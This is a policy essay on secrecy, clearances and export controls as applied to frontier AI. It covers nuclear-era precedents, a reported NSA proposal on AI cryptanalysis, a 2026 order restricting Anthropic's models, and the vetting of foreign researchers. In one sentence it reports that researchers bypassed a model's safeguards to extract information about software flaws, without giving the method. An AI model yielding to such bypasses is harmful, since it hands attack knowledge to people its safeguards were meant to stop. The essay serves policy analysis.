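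*Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein 2012) describes the experiment's report as an official study which found that essentially no secrets remained in designing nuclear weapons. That finding is fair for a first-generation bomb on paper. But nobody built the bomb, so the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium, machine it or make the explosive charges. They also knew from the start that such a bomb worked, which was the most valuable fact, and could use two decades of published nuclear science.

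Los Alamos had completed its implosion design in 1945. Secrecy therefore kept such a design out of reach of a few able newcomers for at most 22 years, and perhaps much less, since the experiment had not been tried earlier. That secrecy had allowed time for other controls, especially on plutonium and enriched uranium.

When the Energy Department released part of the report in 1995, it withheld the entire list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. The list could save another designer a good deal of work, because the physicists had spent much of their time working out which public facts mattered and how they fitted together. But withholding it also meant treating a selection of public facts as secret, which the government had already tried to do in court.

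### United States v. The Progressive

In 1978 The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine, commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate science courses. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewed employees. He had no clearance and no official access to secret documents, though someone may have let classified information slip. His article explained the basic design of a hydrogen bomb, in which X-rays from an atomic explosion compress a separate container of fusion fuel.

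A graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology passed a draft to George Rathjens, a professor who had for years challenged his students to design a hydrogen bomb. None of them had succeeded. Rathjens urged the editors not to publish the draft, then sent it to the department, which is how the department learned of it. In March 1979 the editors submitted a final version themselves and rejected the department's request to withhold it.

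Publishers had been more compliant before. In 1950 Scientific American changed an article by Hans Bethe at the Atomic Energy Commission's request and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. To stop Morland's article, the government had to sue. Its lawyers argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if Morland had worked everything out himself, and that the Atomic Energy Act authorized an injunction. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the lawyers argued that this case was different because the hydrogen bomb was a current weapon. They also cited the country's treaty duty not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

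The magazine's lawyers answered that the information was already public and that the First Amendment protected it. Theodore Postol, who worked at the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons designer, also disputed the government's technical claims. Bethe supported the government. Judge Robert Warren relied on written statements and did not let either side cross-examine the other's experts.

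Clearances interfered with the defense. The magazine's lawyers obtained Q clearances to attend closed hearings, but could not tell their clients what they heard there. Morland and the editors refused clearances because the required secrecy agreement would have stopped them from publishing, so they defended their own article without seeing some of the evidence against it.

Warren blocked publication on March 9 and granted a preliminary injunction after a hearing on March 26. He wrote that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He also found that the threatened harm was direct, immediate and irreparable, the standard for prior restraint from the Pentagon Papers case. The government had argued only that publication would substantially increase the risk that other countries would get hydrogen bombs, or get them sooner. A country would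 still have needed an atomic bomb to set off the fusion stage, as well as years of engineering, so it is hard to see how the harm could have been immediate.

The secret was already getting out in other ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren accepted that officials had declassified the report by mistake and that the mistake did not make it public, so he refused to lift the injunction. Scientists at Argonne complained that the government's court statements had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. The government had a rule against confirming leaked secrets, but it practically had to break that rule to win an injunction.

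Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out his own version of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order against The Daily Californian, a student paper. Another newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter on September 16. The government then dropped its cases as moot, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue. The Justice Department later announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

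The government dropped the case while the magazine's appeal was pending, so the appeals court never decided whether Congress could make privately developed knowledge secret. Warren's ruling was a preliminary order from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. It remains a precedent of sorts for an injunction against publishing a dangerous technical idea. The injunction delayed one article for six months and drew much more attention to the idea.

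### Directive 189 and open research

By the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining military advantages from open American research, and the NSA was in a dispute with academics over the publication of cryptography research. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported in 1982 that very little of the damaging loss of technology came from universities. The panel favored strict controls in a few narrow areas over vague restrictions on whole fields.

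President Ronald Reagan largely accepted this advice in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on September 21, 1985. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community." The results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they should consider it before awarding a grant. They may not restrict scientists' reporting of such research if it is unclassified.

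The presidential directive protecting fundamental research has an exception for restrictions in federal statutes. These include the Atomic Energy Act, so a professor cannot publish a bomb design by calling it fundamental research. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, it would also override the directive. Another president could withdraw the directive, and it doesn't protect research that a company pays for and keeps to itself, which includes much of the work on the most capable AI models.

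### University research security in 2026

A university that accepts classified work must enter the same industrial security system as a defense contractor. A government agency sponsors it for a facility clearance, senior university officials obtain personal clearances, and the university provides approved rooms and computers. Researchers then need their own clearances. Many universities refuse such work on campus because students must be able to publish their theses and foreign students could not take part. Some run separate laboratories for it, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

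Most federally funded researchers never need a clearance, but they face research security checks. These focus on foreign money and appointments, which scientists must disclose when they apply for grants. A 2021 presidential memorandum directed agencies to require research security programs at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funds. In 2022 Congress barred federal research awards to people in foreign talent programs it considered malign, such as those that require participants to transfer technology or recruit others. Congress also required security training for key researchers.

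For unclassified Pentagon grants, officials compare a researcher's funding and affiliations with a published list of risk factors. These checks differ from a clearance investigation in depth and purpose. Nobody interviews the researcher's neighbors, and the researcher can publish the results of the funded work. Writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to justify a refusal (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

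Even this lighter review has overwhelmed the Pentagon. Its inspector general found that two staff members were overseeing checks on 27,000 research awards. In 2026 the Pentagon said it would use automated screening, including for AI researchers. David Cattler, who ran DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that such tools are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but that human analysts must still judge context and intent. Leaving the final decisions to people would take far more than two staff members. Some academics also fear that the software will treat ordinary collaboration as a sign of espionage, as the China Initiative did.

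## The NSA's 2026 proposal to require clearances for AI code-breaking research

In late 2026 the NSA was considering requiring people at AI companies to hold a government clearance for some work on cryptography, even if their employers funded all of it. This would be much closer to the nuclear system than research security checks at universities, which concern a scientist's funding and affiliations and leave unclassified findings open. Reuters made the idea public on December 6 in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report's two anonymous sources said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already paused such cryptography research at the agency's request.

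### From private talks to a public warning

Much internet encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary machine. The widely used RSA system depends on that difficulty. A powerful enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. A mathematical shortcut that worked on ordinary computers would create the same danger sooner.

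VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies began discussing this possibility with the government in the summer. They told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

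One of Reuters' two sources said Anthropic's pause began in October, and both said Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had recently paused too. A later New York Times story traced the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI to a request from the NSA. According to a summary of that story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted each company to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

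These accounts differ in places. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the order to the week before the Reuters report, which is hard to reconcile with a pause that began in October.

Meanwhile, the public was worried about a different discovery, which Anthropic had published on November 30. The results, found with AI, concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of respected cryptographers, examined them and found no practical break. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) explains that the proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks.

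The secret findings became public in outline on December 2, when the NSA disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In the same notice, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight large technology companies backed the advice. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, were affected.

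Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

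### Three proposals and no known legal basis

The NSA's proposed rules would require people in the AI industry to have clearances for sensitive cryptography work, make companies limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The agency has shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

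The Atomic Energy Act answers most of these questions for nuclear work, but no comparable statute covers cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption. Officials could try to classify the findings under an executive order, but the government must own or control information to classify it this way, and it is not clear that a company gives up control of a discovery it makes on its own computers. The government could obtain control through a contract, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with KMS Fusion. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally restricted exports of cryptography, could also try to extend its rules.

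KMS signed because the Commission was treating its work as Restricted Data. AI companies face no such law here, but they have other reasons to cooperate. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after secret reviews, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that needs the same officials to approve its next product cannot easily refuse a request about cryptography.

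If the NSA limits clearances to the small teams The New York Times described, it would have far fewer people to vet than the Department of Energy does. Waiting for clearances could still prolong the pause, since defense contractors' staff recently waited about eight months for Top Secret access. Officials can move faster when they want to, as they did for Roger Robb in the Oppenheimer case. They would also have to decide which mathematics requires a clearance, even though a theorem about prime numbers may have no known use in code-breaking until years later.

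The limits on customers resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's rationing of fissionable material more than vetting. An AI company would sell access to a model but block certain uses. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unlike the Commission, which could weigh uranium, an AI company has to infer a customer's purpose from a request, and a bank testing its own encryption may ask for the same analysis as a thief planning to break it.

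The first look has a precedent in the 1946 Act's duty to report atomic inventions. But while Americans are no less safe if their government keeps a bomb design secret, keeping quiet about an encryption flaw in order to read foreign messages leaves American banks and hospitals relying on the flawed system. The NSA both breaks codes and protects American systems, and Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

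The NSA has given people reason for this distrust. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, writes that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the agency's secret efforts to weaken cryptography, including its influence over a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm. In 2026, by contrast, the NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. That is good evidence that the agency wanted to protect American systems in this case, but a permanent rule would need a way to ensure that it did so next time.

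### Who should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide how companies conduct code-breaking research, which he called a "huge national security issue". He said the government should decide "who sees what when". He was speaking on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had complained in 2024 about officials who talked of classifying mathematics. Altman described encryption as a special case, so he was not endorsing clearances for AI research in general. His argument is stronger for cryptography than for most of AI, because the NSA employs people who can judge whether a cryptographic result is dangerous. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an encryption crisis.

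OpenAI has nevertheless joined Anthropic in warning against any government decision to slow legitimate research. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing it will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the cited article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers may need to delay disclosing a dangerous result. She opposes delaying the research itself, because people trust an encryption system only after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

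Researchers at the companies have complained about lost time. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. This comparison overstates the loss, since the pause covered one branch of research and Anthropic could keep improving its models during it. The delay is more worrying for cryptography, because leading American companies were almost idle in that field just as everyone else learned that there were discoveries to be made.

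Reuters' other source said the government might classify the work of cryptographers from outside the United States and then forbid them to read it. The Atomic Energy Act can have the same effect on someone who creates Restricted Data without a clearance. This would happen more often in AI because AI companies employ many foreign experts. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the research for Americans.

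Opposition grew after the report appeared. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, published December 7, Geller (2026) reported that major companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security. Writing for a technology policy institute the same day, Castro argued that limits on finding weaknesses would leave the public and the government more exposed.

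### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The NSA has tried to restrict cryptography research before. Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the serious work in the field. Academics at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then developed public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Security officials expected to keep control of the subject, according to an essay published by CIRSD, an international affairs center.

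In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at a planned symposium could expose the institute and the authors to prosecution under arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that he turned out to work for the NSA. Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, consulted Stanford's lawyer and went ahead, presenting his students' papers himself because the students had more to lose from a prosecution. The following year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing on cryptography would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

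The government could also issue patent secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. Each order lasts up to a year at a time, and an inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

In April 1978, officials sent such orders to two people who did no secret government work. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Carl Nicolai had developed an inexpensive voice scrambler with three partners in Seattle. Davida's university protested publicly, and officials lifted his order within about two months. They lifted Nicolai's after about six. The orders drew attention to little-known inventions, much as the injunction against The Progressive would do the next year.

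The Act would do little to control an AI company's code-breaking results, because it applies only to people who seek patents, and a company that wants to keep an attack secret has no reason to seek one. It can also be absurd when applied to foreign inventors. In 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli scientists at the Weizmann Institute who had already presented their method at conferences abroad. The government soon withdrew the order.

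Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, tried persuasion instead. At his request, the American Council on Education convened a group of academics and officials, which recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, an advisory committee would consider disputes, and the author would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers sent in papers, and the agency seldom objected.

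The voluntary system worked only if everyone who saw a paper respected the agency's wishes. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and the activist John Gilmore obtained one and posted it online. The first look proposed in 2026 is a compulsory version of Inman's system, although it would apply to a handful of companies that can keep their results on internal computers.

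### The export controls of the 1990s

During the 1990s, U.S. export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that computer source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, 2–1. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to court review.

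The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government loosened the rules before the judges could decide again. As in the Progressive case, the government avoided a final ruling on whether it could restrict privately developed technical knowledge. The panel's reasoning would still help anyone who challenged the 2026 proposals. If the NSA could use its first look to block publication indefinitely without a judge's approval, its rule would have the same defects as the export licenses.

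The controls failed in practice because foreign programmers could also write strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to them. Soghoian and Castro expect the new restrictions to fail for similar reasons. Castro also compares the restrictions to the Clipper chip, a 1993 government proposal for encryption hardware to which officials would hold the keys. The administration abandoned the chip after strong opposition and after computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it.

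These precedents are weaker than they look. In the 1990s officials wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreigners and, with the Clipper chip, to have access to Americans' messages. In December 2026 the NSA was urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption while trying to control methods of breaking the old kind. Millions of people wanted encryption software and companies profited from selling it, but far fewer people need a new method of attack, and nobody can sell one openly to the public.

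### How long a mathematical secret lasts

Soghoian's main objection is that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The history of public-key cryptography supports him. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, devised what was essentially the RSA system in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently and published it in 1977.

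Another case supports the NSA's position. In 1974 IBM researchers who were designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew about it and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM did, although no law required it to, and academics did not publish the method until about 1990. A private company can therefore keep an important mathematical secret for many years, at least when few outsiders are looking for it.

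The secrets of 2026 will probably not last nearly as long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and the NSA has since said publicly that weaknesses exist. That knowledge helps others search for them, just as knowing that an atomic bomb was possible helped the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. If Chinese models are 90 days behind, a Chinese laboratory might repeat the discoveries in early 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing their own encryption. This is a rough guess, because the time needed for a particular discovery may differ from the general gap between models.

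Even a short delay would give banks, governments and internet companies more time to change their systems. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages to read later, so a method of attack will remain dangerous after everyone has adopted new encryption. The NSA therefore has a good case for limiting the details to a few vetted people.

The NSA has a weaker case for stopping the research. During a pause, China can't steal new results from American companies, but those companies also can't look for flaws that China may discover itself. The post-quantum standards need this scrutiny most, because the NSA is asking the whole country to rely on them within a few years. Anthropic's lattice results posed no practical threat to those standards, but the next attack might. A clearance requirement would be better than the pause if it let vetted researchers resume their tests soon, but much worse if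 they had to wait eight months for permission.

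## Foreign researchers and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A clearance requirement for AI work would exclude most foreign researchers, even if officials processed applications quickly, because the United States ordinarily clears only its own citizens. Agencies can give a foreigner with rare skills a Limited Access Authorization, but it goes no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data. The citizenship rule is the hardest part of the nuclear system to transfer because AI companies built their workforces without it, whereas the weapons laboratories have hired under it for decades.

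### How much of the workforce is foreign

AI companies do not publish the citizenship of their staff, so the best figures come from lists of successful researchers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identified 217 US-based researchers who ranked in the top 100 by number of papers, by citations or by a combined measure for 2010 to 2021. Seventy percent of them came from abroad or had studied there. Fifty came from China and 14 from India, the next largest group. About 74 percent worked at universities when they published, and by September 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. Many of those from abroad may have become American citizens, who can apply for a clearance like any other citizen.

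The think tank MacroPolo classifies researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they earned their first degree. In its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the worldwide share educated in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, though many of these researchers work in China. At American institutions the share was 38 percent in 2022, just above the 37 percent who had studied in the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. A website also called *The Global AI Talent Tracker* gives a worldwide share of 38 percent for 2024, but its numbers deserve little weight because it puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China in 2019 at 16 percent, compared with 37 percent in MacroPolo's original data.

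Most Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 of them from the 2019 conference and found that six years later 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Companies are still hiring Chinese-born researchers. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven recruits, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

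These counts make it very likely that a citizens-only clearance rule would exclude a large share of the leading companies' staff, though none of the counts measures their citizenship.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and far fewer customers could use it, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

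On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order also covered its foreign employees. They had helped to build the models, which their American colleagues could still lawfully use.

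Officials worried that the models would be misused, and no published account suggests that they suspected anyone on Anthropic's staff. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relays a report from one unnamed source that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. The White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

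The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, invoking a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used, according to an expert cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Customers use a model over the internet while it stays on the company's computers, and export specialists said the regulations do not control remote access. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the Act's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

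Anthropic's foreign staff were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick dropped the model's license requirement for them and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but he kept the requirement for Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

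AI companies had feared such a restriction for weeks. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, according to reporting by The Information described in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026). Companies objected, and President Trump left the idea out of the executive order on AI that he signed ten days before Lutnick's letter. That order set up only voluntary government review of new models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Lutnick's letter in effect imposed the rejected idea on Anthropic for two weeks. After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI had argued forcefully for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*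 (2026).

### One engineer and the deemed export rule

The order could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco because of the deemed export rule. The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a Chinese engineer a restricted chip design is legally much like sending it to China.

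The rule is less strict than the clearance system in one way, because the export regulations do not count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons. An engineer with a green card can therefore work with export-controlled technology on the same terms as a citizen, although she cannot get a Q clearance.

Suppose instead that she is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Her employer would manage her access through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may use controlled technology and on what conditions. Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department looks in them for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI company has an extra difficulty because a model can produce controlled information that nobody stored in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore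 want companies to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

Two sets of rules matter to her. The Commerce Department controls civilian technology with military uses, and the State Department controls weapons information under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). As Khawam and Schnabel read them, her work would divide roughly like this:

| Task | Her position | Reason |
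|---|---|---|
| Reading published research, writing ordinary product code | Open | She receives no controlled technology |
| General research with an unreleased model | Open, with closer vetting and logging | The model is not itself controlled, though some answers might be |
| Work that reaches Commerce-controlled technology, such as some hacking tests | Needs a license | The exceptions for partner countries do not cover China |
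| Tests meant to draw weapons information out of a model | Closed in practice | The State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals |

The license application would cover only her. Officials would read her résumé for signs that she might pass the technology on, and could make approval depend on safeguards in the company's plan. She would have to stay away from the controlled work while she waited. Between June 12 and June 26, she would also have needed a license to ask Mythos 5 any question.

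Her employer's main difficulty is knowing which row a task belongs to. A biologist testing whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen cannot tell beforehand whether the answer will fall under the Commerce rules, the State Department rules or neither. Because of that uncertainty, Khawam and Schnabel would keep her out of certain weapons tests entirely but leave the rest of her job unchanged.

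### Contacts or nationality

Khawam and Schnabel want an employee's contacts and conduct to decide most cases. For most staff, they would check only immigration status and whether the person appears on government lists. People who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing ties to those countries' agents or nationals, and business interests there. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

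Their precedent is a section of the ITAR under which nationality alone does not bar a person from weapons information. It is weaker support than it looks because the section applies to employees of approved companies abroad. An American laboratory can borrow the idea but cannot use the exemption for its own Chinese staff. A contacts test would also flag many of those staff. A Chinese engineer who visits her parents every year and talks to them every week has regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The test helps her only if a reviewer goes on to consider whether anything about that travel or contact is suspicious. It would help a Canadian or Indian colleague more.

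The case for exclusion begins with the risk that a foreign government will coerce a researcher. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to assist intelligence work, and the authorities can threaten relatives who still live there, so an engineer who is loyal to her employer may still give way. Investigators cannot check her years in China without help from the government they are worried about. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Egan*, where it treated close relatives in a hostile country as a fair ground for refusing a clearance. Dismissing an employee who has already copied a model's weights also does not recover the weights.

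There is also at least one real case of a foreign employee stealing AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. His case gives only limited support for excluding foreign citizens, because he was secretly running a company in China while Google employed him, and a review of his business ties might have caught him without such a rule. Other incidents cited in this debate are poor evidence about employees. For example, Metz and Tan mention a 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal messages, but an outside hacker committed it.

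In a hypothetical laboratory, 1,000 of the 5,000 staff are Chinese citizens. If one in 1,000 of the Chinese citizens would steal for China, and one in 10,000 of everybody else, the laboratory should expect 1.4 thieves. Barring the Chinese citizens would remove one of them, or about 71 percent of the risk, but the laboratory would also lose 999 people who had done nothing wrong. If the rule covered only the fifty people who can copy the weights, ten of them Chinese, it would cut the risk within that group by the same 71 percent, and the laboratory would have to find other work for only ten people. Exclusion from a few posts is easy to defend if the tenfold difference in risk is real, but otherwise the rule mostly punishes people for where they were born.

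Excluding foreign researchers from frontier models in general would do much more harm, partly because some of them might go to work in China. The critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Fortune (2026), predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return there. It is too soon to know whether he was right, and the finding that 87 of 100 had stayed predates the order. But even a few departures can matter a great deal, as Qian Xuesen's did. One of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left is Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Staff may also leave over much less than a ban. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

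### Fermi's papers and DeepSeek's passports

A citizenship requirement would have kept Enrico Fermi, one of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists, off the project. He was still an Italian citizen when he ran the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the government had classed him as an enemy alien until that October. He became an American citizen in 1944. In 1940, Army investigators had advised against employing either him or Leo Szilard on secret work because they suspected Fermi of fascism and Szilard, a Jewish refugee, of being pro-German. If the government had followed that advice, the project would have lost two of the people who started it.

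Foreign birth was also a poor predictor of espionage. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, only Klaus Fuchs was foreign, and an allied government had sent him. But the comparison with Chinese staff today is imperfect. Fermi and Szilard had fled the governments the bomb was meant to defeat, and Germany and Italy were unlikely to regain their loyalty. By contrast, many Chinese researchers left home to study and remain on good terms with people there.

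China restricts its AI researchers' travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported that March that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These measures are more like the United States' treatment of Qian between 1950 and 1955 than like a clearance. They keep knowledge in the country without anyone having to decide whom to trust, but they cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad.

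Chinese limits on researchers' travel also make an American mistake harder to reverse. If an American laboratory shuts out a Chinese researcher in June, she might be allowed back by July, as Anthropic's staff were. But if she has gone home in the meantime and joined a company that keeps her passport, she may not be able to return.

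## Vetting run by AI companies

AI companies can vet their own staff without a new law or an order from the Commerce Department. At least one, Google, has suffered a serious theft by an employee, Linwei Ding, the engineer whose case featured in the argument over Chinese researchers. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarizes the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded and ran another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

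According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office entrance.

On August 20, 2026, a federal judge threw out the espionage part of Ding's January conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Chhabria upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." In October the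 State Department nevertheless sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. By then Ding was appealing the rest of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

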